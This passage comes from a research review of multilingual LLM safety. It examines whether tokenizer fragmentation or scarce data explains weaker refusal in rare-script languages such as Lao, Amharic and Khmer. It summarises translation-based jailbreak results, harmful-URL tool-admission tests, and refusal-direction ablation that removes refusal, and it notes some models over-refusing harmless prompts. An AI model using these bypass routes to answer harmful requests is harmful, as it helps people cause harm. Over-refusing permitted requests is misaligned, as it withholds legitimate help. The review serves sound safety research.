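The two-script tests change how familiar the text looks as well as how finely the tokenizer splits it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, changed only the splitting. They gave three models ordinary English test questions, but split the words more finely than the tokenizer normally would, either at random or into single characters. The models had not been trained on text split like this. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, they kept most of their usual performance:

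| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

An English letter is one byte, so the single-character version is as finely split as text can be. Finer splitting generally did more harm, and models that were better to begin with lost less. Splitting into characters helped with a few tasks. Llama 3.1 counted letters in words more accurately (73.5% against 66.5%) and was better at describing what code does (82.9% against 68.6%).

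Models not yet trained to follow instructions responded to finely split questions with garbled text. The problem was more in their writing than their reading, since the base version of Llama 3.1 still repeated 90.8% of oddly split words correctly, almost as many as the instruction-tuned version. Both versions seemed to mistake odd splits for misspellings. When Zheng and colleagues gave them pairs of words, one misspelled and one only split oddly, the models did little better than chance at picking out the misspelled word.

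This experiment may understate the harm to a rare script, because the models know English very well and each token was a whole letter, whereas each token in byte-level Amharic is a third of a character. But it may also overstate the harm, because the English splits were new to the models, while a model that reads Amharic in bytes has done so throughout its training.

### How much of the loss does fragmentation explain?

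AfriMMLU takes its questions from MMLU, an English exam that Zheng and colleagues also used, so a rough comparison is possible. An English word averages about 6.1 bytes, including its space, and normally takes 1.2 to 1.3 tokens, so splitting it into single characters adds about 4.8 tokens. On MMLU, this splitting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 24.0 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by 7.3 points, or about 5 and 1.5 points for each extra token per word.

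Among the African languages, each extra token per word was associated with scores 11 points lower on average for Llama 3.1 405B, and about 15 points lower for Qwen2.5 32B in geography and microeconomics. If an extra token did as much damage in these languages as in English, fragmentation would explain between a tenth and a half of this drop. The true share could well be lower, because the models in the African test were much larger than those in the English test, and stronger models seem to cope better with unusual token splits.

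The training experiments also suggest that fragmentation has a small effect. BPB was 3% to 4% worse with a bad tokenizer, but less than 1% worse when the models were trained on the same amount of text. Scarce data therefore probably accounts for most of the comprehension loss in these languages, and fragmentation for a smaller part.

None of these controlled experiments covered a script that a model processes byte by byte and rarely saw in training, so that estimate might not hold for one. The two causes are also hard to separate there, because a model can learn which bytes form which characters only from text in the script.

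## How often do models refuse harmful requests in rare scripts?

The difference in refusal rates between English and languages with little training text varies a lot between models, and few researchers have measured it in rare scripts. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 207 safety studies and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. Most low-resource languages that researchers do test, such as Zulu, Yoruba and Igbo, use Latin letters.

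### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. Human raters then labelled each reply as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. These are some of the results:

| Language | Script | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
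| Chinese | Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Thai | Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | Latin | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | Latin | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | Latin | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | Latin | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 engaged with 79% of the requests in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). All four use Latin letters, so this result provides little evidence about rare scripts. The paper's data are also evidence against fragmentation as the main cause of low refusal rates. GPT-4's tokenizer used more than twice as many tokens for Hindi as for Zulu, yet GPT-4 refused 92% of the requests in Hindi and 17% in Zulu.

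Fragmentation may still have had a smaller effect. Among the non-English languages that Yong and colleagues class as high-resource, GPT-4 engaged with harmful requests most often in Hindi. Among the mid-resource languages, it did so most often in Bengali and Thai. All three are written in abugidas, which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into many small tokens, but they may also have had less training text than the other languages in their groups.

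Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, began with a pilot of 15 prompts in 30 languages, including Burmese. ChatGPT's share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. For the main test, native speakers translated 315 requests into nine languages, which removed most of the doubt about translation. The unsafe shares were much lower this time:

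| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and only Bengali was in a non-Latin script. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the Bengali requests and, judging from the group average, about 8% of those in the other two languages. Fragmentation alone doesn't seem to explain this difference, because GPT-4 had the same tokenizer and a much smaller difference, with 12.7% in Bengali and about 9% in the other two. Deng and colleagues also reduced ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English from 10.2% to 4.0% by fine-tuning it on 500 examples in ten languages, without changing the tokenizer.

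### Refusal in more recent models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 47 of the same prompts translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). They conclude that translation alone no longer bypasses most safeguards.

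That may be right, but their comparison with 2023 exaggerates the improvement. They compare their Swahili results with a rate of 83.49% from Deng and colleagues. ChatGPT's unsafe rate for plainly translated Swahili can't have been above about 16.5%, or the low-resource average would have been higher, so the 83.49% must come from a separate test in which Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak instruction to every request.

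Other recent studies still find large gaps in refusal rates. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini refused 47% of harmful prompts in English and 1% in Yoruba, while Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused none of the Yoruba prompts. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a smaller Nigerian language, but it used only 14 prompts per language, so one prompt changes a rate by about seven points. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers 23 languages, also finds a gap.

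Plenty of training text in a language doesn't guarantee good safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested two models with jailbreak prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them responded acceptably only about half the time.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) has the most useful recent figures on Indian scripts. It reports how often four open models refused harmful prompts when a cue suggested that they were in real use:

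| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 76.9% | – |

Gemma 3 refused harmful requests more often in every Indian language than in English, while Qwen3 refused them less often in all of those languages. This fits the fragmentation explanation, because Gemma 3's tokenizer needs far fewer tokens for Hindi than Qwen3's does. But the two models were also trained differently, and Qwen2.5 is a counterexample because it refused slightly more often in Hindi and Bengali than in English, even though its tokenizer also fragments both languages heavily.

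In the same study, the models were also told outright that they were in an evaluation. Qwen3's refusal rate in Kannada rose from 63.8% to 88.9%, and the gap with English shrank from 17 points to under 3. The tokenizer was the same in both conditions, so fragmentation can't have made most of these requests unrecognisable. Some of the rise could come from general caution, though, which would also increase refusals of harmless requests.

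### Whether models open a harmful web page

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran a more detailed test that includes a rare script, Lao. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request included the URL of a web page that directly helps with the harmful task. The model had a tool for opening pages and was instructed to consider first whether the request was appropriate and safe.

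A model could decline to open the page, or it could open the page and then refuse to help. The admission rate is the share of requests for which the model opened the page. The harm rate is the share of answers given after opening the page that GPT-4o judged harmful. In the main test, only the language of the request changed, while the page and the instructions stayed in English.

The mean admission rate was 46.9% in English and 67.4% across the other six languages, and every model's average was higher in those languages than in English. Nawal and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the requests. They showed each model a translated request without the tool and asked it to summarise the request in English and label it harmful or safe. GPT-4o then checked whether the summary gave the right goal.

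The table combines the results of the two tests for four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and four closed ones (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4). The Amharic figures are from a supplementary test that had no comprehension probe.

| Models | Language | Understood | Admission rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | English | 99.2% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
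| Small open | Hindi | 82.3% | 83.1% | 56.5% |
| Small open | Igbo | 10.0% | 92.2% | 51.5% |
| Small open | Amharic | – | 91.2% | 53.8% |
| Small open | Lao | 27.1% | 92.7% | 49.4% |
| Closed | English | 99.8% | 39.1% | 46.5% |
| Closed | Hindi | 97.8% | 43.4% | 65.2% |
| Closed | Igbo | 73.5% | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| Closed | Amharic | – | 57.6% | 69.8% |
| Closed | Lao | 94.7% | 75.9% | 55.0% |

Both groups opened far more harmful pages in Lao than in English, but probably for different reasons. The small models understood 27.1% of the Lao requests, so they often complied without understanding the request. The closed models understood 94.7% and still opened most of the pages.

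Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for part of the closed models' increase, because it opened every page in Lao, compared with 39.5% in English and 44.6% in Amharic. The average for the other three still rises from 38.9% to 67.8%. The increase was much smaller for two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which opened 33.1% of the pages in English and 39.1% in Lao.

To check whether models simply use tools more freely outside English, Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones to summarise a page. They tested eight models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, but not in Lao. The closed models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. They opened about 95% of the pages for harmless requests in both languages, but accepted 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The small models barely distinguished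 between the two in Igbo, opening 93.7% of the pages for harmless requests and 92.2% for harmful ones.

When the request contained no address and the closed models had to choose one themselves, they also opened pages more often in Lao (37.2%) than in English (14.9%).

Comparing Lao and Igbo helps test whether fragmentation weakens safeguards, because they have about the same amount of text in mC4, a large multilingual web collection (0.1 and 0.09 billion tokens), but Igbo uses Latin letters and Lao has its own script. Averaged over all ten models, admission rose by 28.3 points in Lao and 27.5 in Igbo. If fragmentation did much to weaken safeguards, the increase should have been clearly larger in Lao. This is only one pair, but the result agrees with the study's separate finding that bytes per character did not predict admission.

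### When a harmless answer isn't a refusal

The small models' harm rate was lower in Lao (49.4%) than in English (64.3%), but this alone doesn't show that they are safer in Lao. A model may refuse because the request is harmful. It may also decline because it can't read or write the language well, which Nawal and colleagues call language deflection, or misunderstand the request and produce something generic, irrelevant or garbled. A judge that checks only for harmful content gives all three cases the same label.

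Nawal and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, sort a sample of the harmless answers. In English, 70.1% of the small models' harmless answers were refusals. In Lao only 23.3% were, and 71.2% were deflections or unusable answers. For the closed models, refusals made up 90.9% in English and 88.2% in Lao. The researchers then estimated how all answers divided up after a model had opened the page, combining Lao with Igbo, Swahili and Haitian Creole:

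| Models | Language | Harmful | Refused | No usable answer | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Small open | Four low-resource languages | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Closed | English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Closed | Four low-resource languages | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The small models' harm rate was 11.6 points lower in the low-resource languages than in English. They didn't refuse more often, but their unusable answers rose by 13.8 points. The pattern also holds for individual requests when those about copying copyrighted text are excluded. On requests that the small models understood, their harm rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the low-resource languages. On requests they didn't understand, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. It presumably stayed above half because the models could repeat what the English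 page said.

A better tokenizer might therefore not make a model safer. If it helped a small model understand Lao but the model still had not learned to refuse in Lao, the model could give more harmful answers than before.

Poor understanding can't explain much of the closed models' behaviour in Lao. When asked directly whether the requests were harmful, they labelled 78.7% harmful in Lao, compared with 90.5% in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 73.0% of the Lao requests harmful, although it had opened every page.

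The harm figures for Lao are less certain than the admission rates, which come directly from the record of tool calls. No native speaker checked the Lao harm labels, and no human checked how GPT-5.4 mini sorted the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated some of the same Lao answers, its ratings matched GPT-4o's on 72.7% of them. In most of the mismatches, only GPT-4o labeled the answer harmful.

### Studies that find more refusal, or no clear effect

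*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, translated by native speakers. Refusal was high in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu, which tend to have less training text than Hindi. This seems to contradict the idea that models refuse less in languages with less training text.

A quarter of the prompts were harmless, and some models refused many of those too. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. Yet 45.5% of Mistral's answers across all languages were unsafe. A model might refuse a request simply because it can barely process the text, so fragmentation could raise refusal rates as well as lower them. Over-refusal may also partly explain Gemma 3's very high refusal rates in Telugu and Kannada.

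The benchmark's labels make its refusal rates hard to compare with others. The judge could label an appropriate refusal either "refusal" or "safe", so the true refusal rates are probably higher than reported. The judge could also label a factual error "unsafe", which counts against weak models even when they do nothing dangerous.

Newer models seem to refuse harmless requests less often, at least on medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 2.0% of harmless medical questions in Zulu and none in English. Across nine languages, GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash declined none.

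Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, found that language had little effect on how easily agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can be misused. In their test, another model plays a user who pursues a harmful task over several turns and makes up to ten attempts. They compared languages using a hazard ratio, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, divided by the same chance in English. A ratio above 1 means the agent is easier to misuse in that language than in English.

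For GPT-5.1, none of the six other languages differed clearly from English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in Urdu (95% interval 1.18 to 2.08), but also in French and Ukrainian. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and especially in Telugu (0.44 to 0.74). Talokar and colleagues attribute this mainly to mistakes in using the tools, so it is probably another case of a model failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them. On harmless tasks, all three models did about equally well in every language.

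These results don't rule out an effect in rare scripts. Urdu and Telugu were the lowest-resource languages in the test, and both have far more text online than Lao or Khmer. The interval for GPT-5.1 in Telugu, 0.87 to 1.69, is also wide enough to include a sizeable difference. An attacker's persistence may affect refusals more than the language does. Deng and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when adding a jailbreak instruction raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate to 72% in English and an average of 81% in other languages.

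### Translation quality as a confound

Most of these studies use machine translation, which is worst in the languages with the least data. A bad translation can make a harmful request sound innocent, so the model has less reason to refuse. It can also turn the request into nonsense, so the model has nothing harmful to answer.

Marx and Dunaiski tried to measure this with conversations of several turns. They first sent machine-translated conversations to the models automatically. Then they asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in a harmful answer:

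| Language | Automated | Human | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but the success rate in English rose by more than the rates in Zulu and Xhosa, even though English needed no translation. The gains could come entirely from people adapting to a model's replies, which a fixed automated attack can't do. Skill mattered too, since success rates for individual Zulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%. Bad translation probably lowered the automated success rates in Zulu and Xhosa, where the models gave more irrelevant and garbled answers, but the experiment can't show by how much.

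Nawal and colleagues ran a better check by translating the Igbo requests back into English before giving them to the closed models. Admission fell from 73.3% to 50.0%, still above the 39.1% rate for the original English requests, so about a third of the increase remained. Because the models were now reading English, that third must come from changes in wording, some of which the second translation may have introduced. The other two thirds depended on the request being in Igbo.

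They didn't repeat this check in Lao, but poor translation doesn't seem to explain the Lao result. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 262 of the 296 Lao translations as fully preserving both the meaning and the harmful intent. On those 262 requests, admission across the ten models was 29.4 points higher in Lao than in English, compared with 28.5 points on the full set.

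## Do fragmented inputs fail to activate the model's representation of harm?

In several small open models, harmful requests in Amharic, Khmer and other languages with heavily fragmented scripts still tend to produce a stronger internal signal of harm than harmless requests do. The signal is weaker than in English, but studies so far don't show that fragmentation is the cause.

If fragmentation explains why a model answers harmful requests in rare scripts, its internal activations for those requests should look much like its activations for harmless ones. If scarce training data is the cause, the model could represent harm weakly, or represent it normally but not have learned to act on it. A normal representation would therefore count against the fragmentation explanation, while a weak one would fit either explanation.

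### The harmfulness direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Activations for harmful and harmless requests tend to be in different parts of that space. The harmfulness direction points from the average activation for harmless requests towards the average for harmful ones.

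To find it, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model. For each prompt x they record the activation h(x) at the last token, in one chosen layer. If m_H is the average activation for the harmful prompts and m_N the average for the harmless ones, the direction is

v = (m_H − m_N) ÷ ‖m_H − m_N‖,

where ‖ ‖ means length, so that v always has a length of 1. A prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activation onto that direction:

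s(x) = h(x) · v.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A higher score means the activation lies further towards the harmful side.

Each prompt gets one score, whether the tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens or 60, so a higher token count doesn't by itself lower the score. Fragmentation could lower it only by making it harder for the model to extract the prompt's meaning and pass it to the last token.

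Suppose activations had only two numbers. In English, the harmful prompts average (6, 5) and the harmless ones (3, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6 and the average harmless one scores 2.6. Suppose also that the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. Here are six prompts in another language, scored with the English direction:

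| Prompt | Activation | Score | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (3, 2) | 3.4 | No |
| Harmful 2 | (4, 2) | 4.0 | No |
| Harmful 3 | (2, 4) | 4.4 | No |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | No |
| Harmless 2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | No |
| Harmless 3 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | No |

Every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the model has the information it needs to tell them apart, but it refuses none of them because all the scores are too low. A threshold of 3 would separate the six prompts perfectly, and some researchers try to restore refusal by recalibrating the score in this way. Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, but they refuse more often when the score is higher.

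Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. It is the share of all harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. The table has nine such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all of them, so the AUC is 1. If the first harmful prompt scored 2.1 instead of 3.4, it would score lower than the third harmless prompt, and the AUC would be 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Lowering every score in a language by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, so a model can have a high AUC without refusing any prompts.

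### Shared directions, blurred groups

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate. They computed a direction for each language with nearly the same formula and called it the refusal direction because they chose the layer and token position where it affected refusal most.

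The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction from a model's activations made the model refuse far less often in the other languages too, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect. Adding a direction made the models refuse more. Refusal therefore seems to depend on much the same mechanism in every language where it works well.

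To explain why it often fails outside English, Wang and colleagues looked at how clearly the harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The silhouette is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. The table compares it with the share of harmful requests that two of the models failed to refuse:

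| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: not refused | Llama 3.1 8B: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: not refused | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

English has the clearest separation in both models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that blurred groups are a key reason refusal fails in other languages. The Gemma figures fit this conclusion well, but the Llama figures don't. Llama separates the Yoruba prompts better than the German ones, yet it failed to refuse 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts form compact groups, which raises the silhouette even when the groups lie close together. If so, the silhouette is a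 poor guide to refusal in Yoruba.

Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, was also the only language in their test with very little training text. They caution that the results may not extend to languages with extremely limited data.

### Harm that the model registers but doesn't act on

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* extends the same prompts to 23 languages and reaches a different conclusion. Its six low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, include four in scripts that tokenizers often fragment heavily: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The table gives the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, in that order:

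| Language | Script | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 66.3% / 3.4% | 92.7% / 1.4% | 67.0% / 1.2% |
| Swahili | Latin | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
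| Burmese | Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% |
| Khmer | Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 67.0% / 5.8% | 40.9% / 4.8% |

In Amharic, Qwen2.5 refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones, so its refusals didn't distinguish between the two. But the models didn't do clearly worse in the four rare scripts as a group than in the two Latin-script languages, Swahili and Yoruba. On average, the three models refused 43% of harmful requests in the rare scripts and 46% in the Latin-script languages. They refused 7% of harmless requests in the rare scripts and 15% in the Latin-script languages, mainly because they refused so many in Yoruba.

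These rates don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals. Small models produce many such replies in languages they handle poorly, as Nawal and colleagues found in Lao.

The researchers tested whether the models represented the harm by computing a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and using it to score prompts in the other 13. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. Removing this direction from the models' activations greatly reduced refusals in the high-resource languages, so the models use it when they refuse.

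In the low-resource languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but their average score was lower than in high-resource languages, as in the two-dimensional example. Pushing Qwen2.5's activations along the harmfulness direction made it refuse more harmful requests in these languages, but reaching its highest refusal rate took a larger push than in high-resource languages.

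Low scores don't explain every failure. In one test, a small classifier marked 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts as harmful, and the researchers strengthened the harm signal for those prompts. Qwen2.5 still failed to refuse about six in ten of them. Something between the harm signal and the reply must also be failing in Amharic.

The lower scores might also come partly from translation. The researchers translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. For harmful prompts, similarity was at least 93 out of 100 in every high-resource language but only 88 in Khmer. If a translation loses some of the harmful meaning, a low score may be correct.

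### How poor clustering and good ranking can both hold

The silhouette can disagree with the AUC because the silhouette uses the distances between prompts, which depend on everything that affects the activations, including topic, length and style. The AUC uses only each prompt's position along the harmfulness direction.

For example, two harmful prompts might lie at (1, 0) and (1, 10) and two harmless ones at (0, 0) and (0, 10), where the first number reflects harm and the second reflects something unrelated, such as topic. The harmfulness direction is (1, 0), so the harmful prompts score 1 and the harmless ones score 0, which gives a perfect AUC of 1. But each prompt is 10 units from the other prompt in its group and, on average, only about 5.5 units from the prompts in the other group. The silhouette is therefore (5.5 − 10) ÷ 10, or about −0.45, which suggests that the groups are badly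 mixed.

The two findings also agree more than they seem to. Wang and colleagues found that the harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones, which is where prompts with reduced harmfulness scores would lie.

An AUC of 0.85 also leaves considerable overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold set to refuse 10% of harmless prompts would catch about 57% of harmful ones, compared with about 85% at an AUC of 0.95. In the low-resource languages, the model actually refused an average of 9.8% of harmless prompts and 43.9% of harmful ones. In a language with an AUC near 0.85, the overlap could therefore account for much of the drop in refusal, even if the model acted on its harm signal as well as possible. This estimate is rough, and a single direction may not capture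 all the information the model has about harm. But it suggests that weak separation and failure to act on the harm signal both contribute, in proportions that vary by language.

### What the choice of harmless prompts changes

The AUC may also be inflated. The harmful prompts come mainly from AdvBench, a collection of requests for help with crimes and other harm, while the harmless ones are everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A model could rank the two sets well by topic or style without distinguishing a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

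Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of nearly the same wording and length, and translated both into 17 languages. They then trained a separate classifier for each language to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of three small models. In the languages with more data, including Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85, even where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell almost to chance in the later layers.

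That contrasts with the result for Yoruba in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, although both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The matched prompts are one likely reason for the difference. Another is that the earlier result comes from the middle layers, where the harmfulness direction has the most effect on refusal.

Yoruba and Zulu use Latin letters, and Zulu is only mildly fragmented. So a model's harm signal can nearly disappear without heavy fragmentation, and it can remain in a language that many tokenizers fragment badly. Ifebi and colleagues didn't test Amharic, Khmer or Burmese, and the results with matched prompts could be better or worse in those languages.

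They also disagree with Wang and colleagues about whether languages share a direction. They compared the part of the activation space that best separates harmful from harmless prompts in each language with the same part for English. The angle between the two was 40 to 65 degrees even for high-resource languages, and close to 90 degrees, meaning nothing in common, for the lowest-resource ones. Some of this may come from the method, because with 385 pairs of prompts and thousands of dimensions, many different classifiers fit equally well. Two languages could therefore get very different classifiers by chance, a problem that affects averages less.

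A third study, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), used averages over 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to examine Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages. In the middle layers, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The distance between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. The formula for v divides out this distance, so languages can share a direction even when the harm signal is much weaker in some of them.

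Kompella and Mahajan also compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. The difference was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction and largest in the last layers. The model therefore seems to register harm at one stage and produce the refusal at a later one, which allows it to register harm in Tamil without refusing. Closed models may behave similarly, since those that Nawal and colleagues tested in Lao usually recognised harmful requests when asked but still complied with most of them.

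The weaker signal in Indian languages may not come from fragmentation, since Sarvam designs its models for these languages and its earlier tokenizer handled Nepali fairly well. Sarvam-30B also reasons before it answers, mostly in English letters, even when it replies in an Indian language. It can restate a request in ordinary English tokens before deciding what to do. The small models in the other studies normally don't do this.

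### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues tested only one low-resource language to support their claim that refusal works the same way in every language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated their procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, using only Qwen2.5 14B. The study's compliance rate is the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse, so it may include useless replies.

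| Language | Compliance | Silhouette | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

In this model, the silhouette score follows compliance closely across languages, with only Tajik and Bashkir out of order. Adding the English direction made the model refuse nearly every harmful request in Belarusian and more than half of those in Tajik and Bashkir, so the model can still refuse in those two languages.

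Ivanova also tested whether each language's own direction controls refusal in the others. She removed one direction at a time from the model's activations and measured how much compliance rose. Tajik compliance starts at 92%, so it can rise by at most 8 points. To allow for this, she divided the rise by the largest rise possible:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before).

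An effect of 1 means all remaining refusals disappeared, and 0 means nothing changed. The English direction had a large effect on all four languages, including 0.81 on Bashkir. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well on English and Belarusian, less well on Tajik, and had an effect of only 0.13 on Bashkir. The Bashkir direction had an effect of 0.01 on English and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, when it should have reduced refusals.

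Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, an effect of 0.63, and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%. The Tajik direction therefore contains some of the signal that the model uses to refuse, although it had no effect on Tajik itself. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language is too strong for the Tajik direction.

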